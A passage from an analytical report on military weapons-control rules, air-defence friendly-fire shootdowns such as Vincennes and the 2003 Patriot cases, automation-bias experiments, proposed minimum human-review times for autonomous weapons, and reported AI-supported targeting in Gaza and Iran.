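| Separate identification and engagement authority | Track needs a label, preparation or an order to fire | Holder of each authority, often at different headquarters | None stated | Hold fire if the unit needs permission, except in self-defence; if all contact is lost, its commander decides |
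| Aegis doctrine statements and command by negation | Track meets preset criteria, or a subordinate announces an action | Officer who activated the statement, or the subordinate | The target's approach | Proceed |
| Collateral damage estimation | Estimated harm to civilians | Commander named for the operation; special review for the gravest cases | None stated | No strike without approval, except in self-defence |
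| Reserved decisions and escalation-of-force steps | Restricted target or weapon, or a person who keeps approaching | Higher authority for restricted targets; soldiers on the spot for self-defence | None stated for approvals; distance limits the steps | Hold fire while waiting for approval; take the next step if the person ignores a warning |

Together, the rules supply nearly every column of an escalation matrix except the time limit. They are also better suited to lost communications than to a superior who is slow to decide. A battery commander who loses radio contact can act on the last orders received, but the loss-of-contact rule does not help if headquarters is still in contact and has not yet decided.

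### Could autonomous weapons use the same rules?

*Machines Under Command*, a 2026 essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine *The American Mind*, argues that the US military can govern autonomous weapons with the weapons control statuses it already has. According to the essay, soldiers do not seek approval for every shot because the commander made the controlling judgment when choosing the status. It argues that the same commander could choose a status for a machine and would answer for the result in the same way.

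The choice of weapons status would depend on how hard it is to tell enemies from others. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic, the essay would allow autonomous weapons to attack warships under weapons tight or free. In central Tehran they would be on weapons hold, and a person would have to authorise each attack. The essay argues that doctrine should reserve the most permissive statuses for places where telling targets apart is "genuinely simple". It adds that a status is "a decision with a name and an owner", which would make it easier for the public to hold the military to account.

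A calculation with invented numbers supports the emphasis on place. Suppose software mislabels 1% of enemies as harmless and 1% of everything else as hostile. If ten enemy ships are among ten others, it will on average label 9.9 enemy ships and 0.1 of the others as hostile, so about 1% of its "hostile" labels will be wrong. With 190 other ships, the share rises to 16%. In a city with ten enemy vehicles among 10,000 others, it reaches 91%. Weapons tight would therefore be far more dangerous in the city, even though the software is equally accurate in all three cases.

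The main objection is that these orders can be so short only because trained people interpret them at the moment of firing. The US Navy's *Fleet Warfare* (2021) describes its doctrine as "authoritative but not prescriptive" and says that applying it requires judgment. A crew on weapons tight may notice that a supposedly hostile aircraft is climbing along a civilian route, and wait, though several air-defence accidents show that crews do not always notice. Self-defence is even harder to hand over because it can depend on whether someone has shown hostile intent. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, warns that AI cannot yet interpret intent accurately.

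Even weapons hold, the essay's most cautious setting, permits a unit to fire in self-defence under the Joint Chiefs' definition. An autonomous weapon in Tehran that followed the order literally could attack anyone its software classified as an attacker. A commander would have to remove the self-defence exception or define it precisely to get the restriction the essay calls for.

Two other critics doubt that the machines will be dependable enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where current AI is most fragile, such as when communications fail. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that developers can update targeting software across many units faster than the military can revise its rules. An update could change which ships a weapon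 labels hostile while its orders remain "weapons tight".

Even now, people do not always interpret their orders at the moment of firing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that some air-defence systems can detect and engage targets automatically when there are too many for a crew to handle, and these systems also operate under weapons control status. An Aegis crew interprets its orders earlier, when it writes and activates a doctrine statement. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) explores a general form of this idea, in which people would authorise a machine's future actions through "advance control directives" and remain morally and legally responsible for them.

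The reply succeeds for weapons like Aegis, because the crew can describe targets by speed, height and course, and is on board to switch the system off. The essay needs a broader precedent, because "hostile" can't be described that way in a city, and even at sea it depends on what the software has been trained to recognise. Commanders could still use weapons control status to show everyone how much freedom they have given a machine, but each status would need something like a doctrine statement with measurable criteria, which someone retests after every software update.

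It would also need an expiry time. A crew cut off under weapons free can see that the fighting has stopped and choose not to fire. An autonomous weapon in the same position would keep its last status for as long as it could operate, unless the commander had set a time for that status to lapse.

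## What went wrong when air-defence crews had seconds to decide?

Crews working under rules like these have shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft. The four shootdowns that official investigators examined closely all involved Aegis or Patriot, which can carry out most of an engagement automatically. Lack of time explains less than one might expect, since one crew had nearly four minutes and another had about one.

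### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Captain Will Rogers, who held engagement authority, had to deal with the boats and the aircraft at once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, one team in the ship's command centre spent the 3 minutes and 45 seconds after take-off trying to sink the boats.

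The data from the ship's Aegis system were correct. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that the aircraft was at about 3,000 metres and climbing, inside its normal air corridor. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public that it was lower, diving and outside the corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists these discrepancies, along with an overstated speed.

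The error grew as people passed information along. The officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the airline timetable, and the sailor reported that no flight was due. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this mistake partly to the darkness of the command centre, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. Rogers then received a report that an Iranian F-14 was heading for the ship. At that moment a gun jammed, and Rogers ordered a turn so sharp that loose objects flew across the command centre.

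Rogers received a guess about the aircraft's identity as if it were fact. Investigators faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crowe defended Rogers by saying he "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. On that reasoning, an unidentified aircraft counts as hostile until someone shows otherwise. Under weapons tight, crews are supposed to assume the opposite, but the self-defence exception made the decision to fire depend on the captain's belief about the threat.

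More automation might have prevented this accident. An Aegis doctrine statement for sea-skimming missiles would not have applied to the climbing airliner. It would not have applied to a real F-14 either, so the captain would still have had to decide whether to fire on aircraft.

### The Tornado, 2003

Early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent it an electronic query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

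The computer mislabelled the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too broad, covering such missiles from all over the world. The British board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The battery queried the Tornado using Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder automatically answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

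The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes. It also thought that a crew with a fuller view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

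Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time at under ten seconds, which conflicts with the British finding. The group uses the Patriot cases to argue for a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The Tornado case is weak support for that proposal because, by the British finding, the Patriot crew had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still fired at a friendly aircraft. The proposal also exempts defensive systems that must respond without delay, which might include Patriot. A minimum time gives people a chance to check, but the Patriot crew also needed training and information that would have prompted them to do so.

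### The F/A-18, 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a Patriot battery fired, so units put their launchers on standby but left the control system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard led to another shootdown. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's internal efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the accidents.

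Radar interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

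US doctrine separates preparing to fire from deciding to fire, but here a single order covered both. The default was to fire as soon as a launcher was ready. According to Hawley, the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, because it judged that there was enough evidence by then to abort. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias and says the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them. Even if the board was right about the evidence after launch, a reprimand could not fix a procedure in which an order to get ready was also an order to shoot.

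### A small error rate in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the invasion. Over 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 friendly sorties, but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. The share is so high because almost everything in the sky was friendly. Most "hostile" labels would be wrong in a crowded city for the same reason.

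The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but suited these conditions poorly. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

Training made the mismatch worse. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

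Hawley traces the problem to the system's design. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. The war left the Army confident in the system, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience.

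Hawley warned about this reliance on automation in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Major General Michael Vane described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an inadequately trained crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice, but he doubts that better training alone is enough, because people are bad at watching a reliable system for long periods and then intervening quickly.

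### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths. The Navy released its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

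The crew was expecting an attack. The carrier's aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy anticipated. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown", and the crew mistook the first one for an anti-ship cruise missile.

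Several sources of information had failed or were weaker than usual. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and an early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar problems. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the command centre and did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. Like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, they treated a missing reply as evidence about the aircraft when the equipment was at fault.

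The investigators still held the captain responsible. They found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, but also that he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain a clear picture of it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the Gettysburg lacked "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who would challenge a mistake. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the whole strike group but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days.

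Nobody stopped the firing in time. At 11:25 p.m., the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, a duty officer with the power to intervene, "did not negate an engagement" or order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The War Zone says that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

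The ship fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so an officer who wanted to prevent the second launch had at most about a minute. That is too little time for command by negation if the superior is still working out what is happening.

The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships. It says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown, and it has introduced 15 training measures.

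### Losses in the 2026 Iran war

US aircraft have also been lost to friendly fire in the war with Iran, but official findings so far include little about the decisions involved. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during Iranian attacks. All six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports a Congressional Research Service count that also attributes the three losses to friendly fire.

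It is less clear who fired. Press reports summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* suggest that a single Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a missile battery on the ground, shot down all three jets. If so, the case provides little evidence about automated air defence.

On 4 December 2026, a US pilot ejected from an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM preliminarily found that the ejection followed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). A full investigation is under way.

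### What automated defences have stopped

Patriot also did its main job in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles killed anyone in the coalition or caused any damage.

The missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had in 1991, which made them easier to hit. Their short range made interception harder, as did the coalition's wish to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons. Nobody compared the result with manual control, so it does not show how many missiles a human crew would have missed. But even Hawley, a critic of how the Army used the automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and fast for a person to control each step. He adds that a large salvo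 could overwhelm operators who supervise the system too closely.

The US response to the F/A-18 shootdown shows the danger of overcorrecting. The Air Force withdrew engagement authority from Patriot units, even in self-defence, and made them get specific permission for each shot. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so the coalition never found out how the restriction would have affected its defences.

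Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. But the Joint Chiefs' manual from the same year gives an example in which batteries have authority to engage ballistic missiles, so practice may differ between operations.

The Houthis tried to attack US Navy forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg accident, according to a chart in the Navy's investigation that Air Force Times describes. This figure counts attempted attacks, not interceptions, and does not separate automatic engagements from those that a person ordered. The captain of USS Mason, for example, described making engagement decisions personally. The Red Sea record therefore supports using fast, heavily automated sensors and weapons more clearly than it supports letting them fire on their own.

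### Who should have held authority?

The Vincennes case suggests dividing the captain's two jobs between two officers. While Rogers fought the gunboats, another officer could have held authority over air targets, with a duty to check height, course and speed on the display before firing. Any report of a "hostile" aircraft should also have included the evidence for the label and whether anyone had verified it. This would have taken a few seconds of the minutes Rogers had.

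In the Tornado case, the problem is that a battery that loses contact with headquarters gains independence but loses the information it needs to use that independence well. A safer rule would narrow the battery's authority in advance. Without current IFF codes, it could fire only at targets that match weapons the enemy is known to have, and only after using most of the available time to recheck the target. A real anti-radiation missile would then get closer before the crew fired, and commanders would have to weigh that risk against the number of friendly aircraft nearby.

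The F/A-18 case calls for a different safeguard. An order to prepare should never be able to launch a weapon, and whoever gives it should be able to see which mode each battery is in. Automatic fire against ballistic missiles may still be justified during a heavy attack with few friendly aircraft nearby. In the conditions of 2003, a commander could have required a second sensor to confirm the track, since the apparent missile was a false track caused by interference in one radar. However, the links between systems needed for that check were largely missing. The Defense Science Board also recommended more human oversight and control.

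On the Gettysburg, the authority to stop a shot mattered as much as the authority to start one. Starting an engagement can be reserved for a particular post, but anyone who sees a friendly symbol or hears a pilot's warning could be allowed to halt fire on that track. If the halt applied only to that track, the ship could still defend itself against others if the warning was wrong. When IFF is down, a missing reply should no longer count against an aircraft, and the incoming shift should have to confirm that it knows about the fault before taking over engagement authority.

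## Does a person who approves an AI recommendation in seconds exercise judgment?

An approval given in seconds, like the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza, does not show whether the person thought about the target. A better test is whether the person would have refused a wrong recommendation. This is hard to test in war because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong, but researchers running an experiment know the right answers and can give people bad advice on purpose.

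### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 West Point cadets tested in May 2025 with 702 members of the public from nine countries tested in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers selected members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, and participants could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

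The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the chance of switching to the wrong answer was about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

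It isn't clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, but the model showed no significant link between a participant's AI background and following bad advice. The cadets were also better at the task itself, scoring 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores, but not for the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became far more familiar. The difference could come from military training, the kind of person who attends West Point, or the later date.

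The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from software. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that this was much more common than accepting bad advice. The 45% is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, so the easier rounds should have produced about 1,560 cases for the public and 520 for the cadets, including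 those agreements. The analysis covers nearly the same numbers, 1,592 and 516. The researchers count advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so a cadet who was right, and whom the AI confirmed, would count as having rejected correct advice.

### Two AI advisers and 30 seconds

Commanders may have to weigh advice from several systems and wait to learn whether they chose well. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Their participants were 26 video game players, each commanding one side in a simulated naval battle. The players divided five aircraft between defending their own aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another how many should attack. Players made a decision every minute and had 30 seconds to enter it while the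 battle went on. Each played six games of up to seven minutes.

The defensive adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but players scored better if they sent them later and a few at a time. After a bad game, many players noticed that something was wrong and delayed their attacks, but this made less difference to the score than changing their defensive approach would have.

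Every decision had the same 30-second limit, so the experiment cannot show whether more time would have helped. Parakh and Feigh worked out the best strategy from the scores in these games, and they have not yet analysed the players' explanations. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that reviewers will learn from experience which software to distrust. An officer who hears only that the day's strikes went badly may become suspicious of the wrong system. Parakh and Feigh suggest designing software to show how much each decision contributed to the outcome.

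### Earlier experiments

Researchers still cite a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings on automation bias in urgent decisions. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* reports an experiment from the same period in which Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 undergraduates to choose which Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect in flight to a new target. Each student did this once with software that ranked the best missiles and once without it. For half of the students, a separate piece of intelligence made the software's recommendation wrong.

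The students decided faster with the recommendations, but were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. The researchers therefore planned to have the software list the missiles that could reach the target without recommending one. The software would still do the laborious search, but the operator would have to compare the options.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the original version of the aircraft test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answer after AI advice. Their chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. But half the advice was right, so switching was often correct. The West Point study improved on this by separating good advice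 from bad and adding a military group. It did not find that AI background mattered, but its sample was much smaller and its analysis did not test for a rise and then a fall in switching.

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone operation saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave a randomly generated recommendation, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

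The robot told participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% of the time in the second (423 participants). In these cases, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

These participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but extra time was of little use because the image no longer showed the mark and they could check the robot only against their memory. In the easier rounds of the aircraft test, participants could compare the advice with what they had seen, and bad advice misled them far less often. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed. But the contrast suggests that a reviewer needs independent evidence at least as much as time.

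People may resist a machine's advice more when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, participants often doubted that a robot understood right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. These are self-reports, however, and such resistance may offer little protection in targeting. A reviewer who would never let software decide whether an attack is justified may still accept its label of "enemy vehicle", on which the justification depends.

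### How close are these tests to combat?

Junior military personnel do have to identify aircraft from a few features in seconds. The rest of the setting is artificial. The cadets risked nothing and earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but say their task does not resemble real military procedures. A real crew would be under more stress, but also have training, several sensors and colleagues who might notice a mistake.

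The AI in the aircraft test was wrong half the time, and no armed force would knowingly use software with that error rate, so the percentages don't predict how often an officer would approve a bad strike. Better software would make fewer errors, but its users might miss a larger share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study in aviation that a system's interface design can contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

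The tests also don't measure how often people miss a threat because the software failed to raise an alert, since participants always had an aircraft or image in front of them. None of the experiments isolates the effect of a few extra seconds, either. The aircraft test used time limits of 7 and 10 seconds, but it also varied how much of the aircraft was hidden.

### What a reviewer adds

An example with invented numbers shows how useful an approval can be. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, 10 of them wrong. A careful reviewer catches 8 of the 10 but also rejects 5 good recommendations. A hurried reviewer catches 2 and rejects no good ones.

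| | No reviewer | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes approved | 100 | 98 | 87 |
| Wrong strikes approved | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Good strikes rejected | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 10% | 8.2% | 2.3% |

The hurried reviewer stops some of the wrong strikes, but four-fifths still go ahead. All 98 approved strikes had a human reviewer, so a log of approvals would look much the same whether that reviewer checked carefully or hardly at all.

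The careful reviewer prevents six more wrong strikes than the hurried one but loses five more good ones. This is a good tradeoff if the targets are buildings that staff can look at again tomorrow. It could be a terrible one if the strikes are shots at incoming missiles, because wrongly rejecting a single recommendation might lead to the loss of the ship.

Careful review also takes longer. If it takes five minutes per recommendation and hurried review takes 20 seconds, reviewing 100 recommendations takes 8 hours and 20 minutes instead of 33 minutes. Preventing each additional wrong strike takes about 78 more minutes of review. A headquarters planning strikes days ahead can add staff to handle the extra work, but a crew under attack cannot.

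The balance changes as the software improves. Suppose only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewers catch and reject the same proportions as before. The careful reviewer still prevents six more wrong strikes than the hurried one, but now rejects 55 good recommendations. Careful review is then worthwhile only if a wrong strike is at least about nine times as bad as a missed good one. Many people would say that killing a family by mistake is far more than nine times as bad, but a commander defending a ship may disagree if the missed strike would have intercepted an attack.

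Commanders could test whether a reviewer exercises judgment by mixing in recommendations they know to be wrong, with the weapon blocked from firing on them. The share of these that the reviewer rejects directly measures what the approval adds. Commanders would also need to count how many good recommendations the reviewer rejects, since someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

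### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement, and explains why in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. The group says human judgment is "presumptively unreliable" in many situations when there is less time than this. Under the proposal, services and commanders could require longer, for instance where many civilians are nearby.

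Studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars suggest a minimum time for judgment. People need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, according to this research. Their understanding keeps improving after that, but more slowly once about seven seconds have passed. Five seconds falls between those two points.

Driving research supports five seconds over two. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes an earlier simulator study in which few drivers got past a hazard safely with two seconds' warning. Drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. But in another study, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they were already driving.

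Lu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 34 drivers watched animated traffic for between 1 and 20 seconds, then placed the surrounding cars on a map and indicated their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgment of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Five seconds is therefore too short for a driver to take in everything they need to know, let alone an air-defence officer, who needs to judge speed and direction as well as position.

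People also vary widely in how long they need to take over. EE World, an engineering trade publication, describes a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. A minimum time based on a typical person would be too short for slower people.

Driving is an imperfect comparison. A distracted driver has to work out what is happening from scratch, while an officer who has followed a track for several minutes may need only a moment to confirm it. But a driver can look at the road and recognise danger from experience. The officer often sees only symbols showing the software's interpretation, and has to judge identity, intent and the risk to civilians. Without independent evidence, the officer could spend all five seconds looking at a software error and not recognise it.

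The upper end of the argument is weaker. The group says that a delay of about ten seconds made combat identification significantly worse, and treats this as the point at which waiting can become harmful. It doesn't name the study, but the description matches Bryant and Smith's (2011) experiment in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*. Twenty-four participants played infantry soldiers with a hand-held display of friendly positions. When the display ran ten seconds late, they shot at more friendly soldiers, even if they knew about the delay, and hit about as many enemies as before.

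Late information caused the problem in that experiment. Participants did not have ten extra seconds to think, so the result is of little use for deciding how long a reviewer should have. It does show that the battlefield picture must keep updating during any compulsory wait, or the reviewer may approve fire on a place a friendly unit has just entered.

### Is five seconds too short, or too long?

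The group's own example suggests that five seconds is too short. In it, a naval officer's screen shows a fast attack craft with 94% confidence. She has no time to ask what the other 6% contains, whether the radio signal comes from the vessel in the image, or whether the software's training data included that type of hull. Five seconds would not be enough to answer any of these questions. The pause would give her a chance to stop an obvious mistake, since she might notice a friendly symbol or hear a warning over the radio. But even a much longer pause may not be enough, as the Tornado shootdown showed.

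The rule also requires five seconds to pass without requiring anyone to spend them examining the target. If ten recommendations appear together, all ten could legally go ahead five seconds later, after half a second of attention each. Limiting how many recommendations one person may review at a time would address this better than a longer wait.

Others may object that any delay helps an enemy who accepts none. The group agrees that too long a delay could give up an advantage if China or Russia uses systems that fire at machine speed. It answers that US forces already work with slow data links, and that Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. This answer is only partial, because a slow data link uses up time without giving anyone longer to think, and the five-second minimum could add to that delay. The group also puts the existing supervisory windows in the "low single-digit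 seconds", which may be shorter than that minimum.

Its list of exclusions is the better answer. The rule would not apply to active protection systems on vehicles, defences against rockets and mortar shells, or other weapons that intercept incoming munitions. Commanders could waive it for operational need. By default, it would cover lethal decisions about people, ships, vehicles and other platforms when time is not critical.

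A required five-second wait would barely slow planned strikes. For the 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first day of the Iran campaign, the waits would add up to 83 minutes, and many could overlap. But reviewers of planned strikes can usually take far longer than five seconds, and if a law set that minimum, headquarters might treat it as enough.

The delay would matter most in a fight between two platforms, such as when a crew finds its tank in an enemy tank's sights. The enemy tank is not an incoming munition, so the crew would need a waiver before the fight began. Commanders would have good reason to issue waivers widely in heavy fighting, when crews are also most likely to accept whatever the machine recommends. The proposal does not say when a waiver would expire.

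A minimum review time based on what the reviewer has to check would be easier to defend than one figure for every engagement. Suppose that looking for friendly symbols takes 3 seconds, comparing a second sensor takes 7, and searching recent video for civilians takes 30. (These times are invented, and a force would have to measure them with its own crews.) The minimum for that kind of target would be 40 seconds. If the enemy allows only 10 seconds, the reviewer can make the first two checks but not search for civilians. A commander would have to decide beforehand whether the weapon may fire in that area without that search.

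## Who decided what in AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran?

Armed forces have used approvals like these in two recent campaigns. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly approved air strikes on people whom a database called Lavender had marked as militants. In Iran in 2026, US commanders approved strikes on targets the Maven Smart System had helped select. Both armed forces say people made the final decisions. The evidence about Gaza comes mostly from anonymous officers, whom the Israeli military contradicts. Official figures exist for the pace of the strikes in Iran, but accounts of the worst mistake rely heavily on leaks from an investigation that the Pentagon withheld for months.

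### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

The main account of Lavender is Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said the army built Lavender to mark everyone it suspected of belonging to the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking members. +972 Magazine reported that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

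The officers said the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require anyone to check why the software had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) reprinted a passage in which one officer said that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the target was a man. The 20-second figure comes from this one account, and nobody has published a measured average.

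Lavender's reported error rate was 10%, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch few such errors, however long the reviewer spent on it, because most people wrongly taken for militants are likely to be men. For example, if Lavender marked 100 people, 10 of them wrongly, and one of those 10 was a woman, the reviewer would reject her and approve the other 99, including 9 mistakes. The error rate would fall only from 10% to 9.1%.

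Officers also described limits on civilian deaths that varied with the target's rank. In the first weeks of the war, the army reportedly allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The US once used similar casualty cut-off values. By this account, before the 20-second review began, someone senior had already decided how many civilians an attack could kill.

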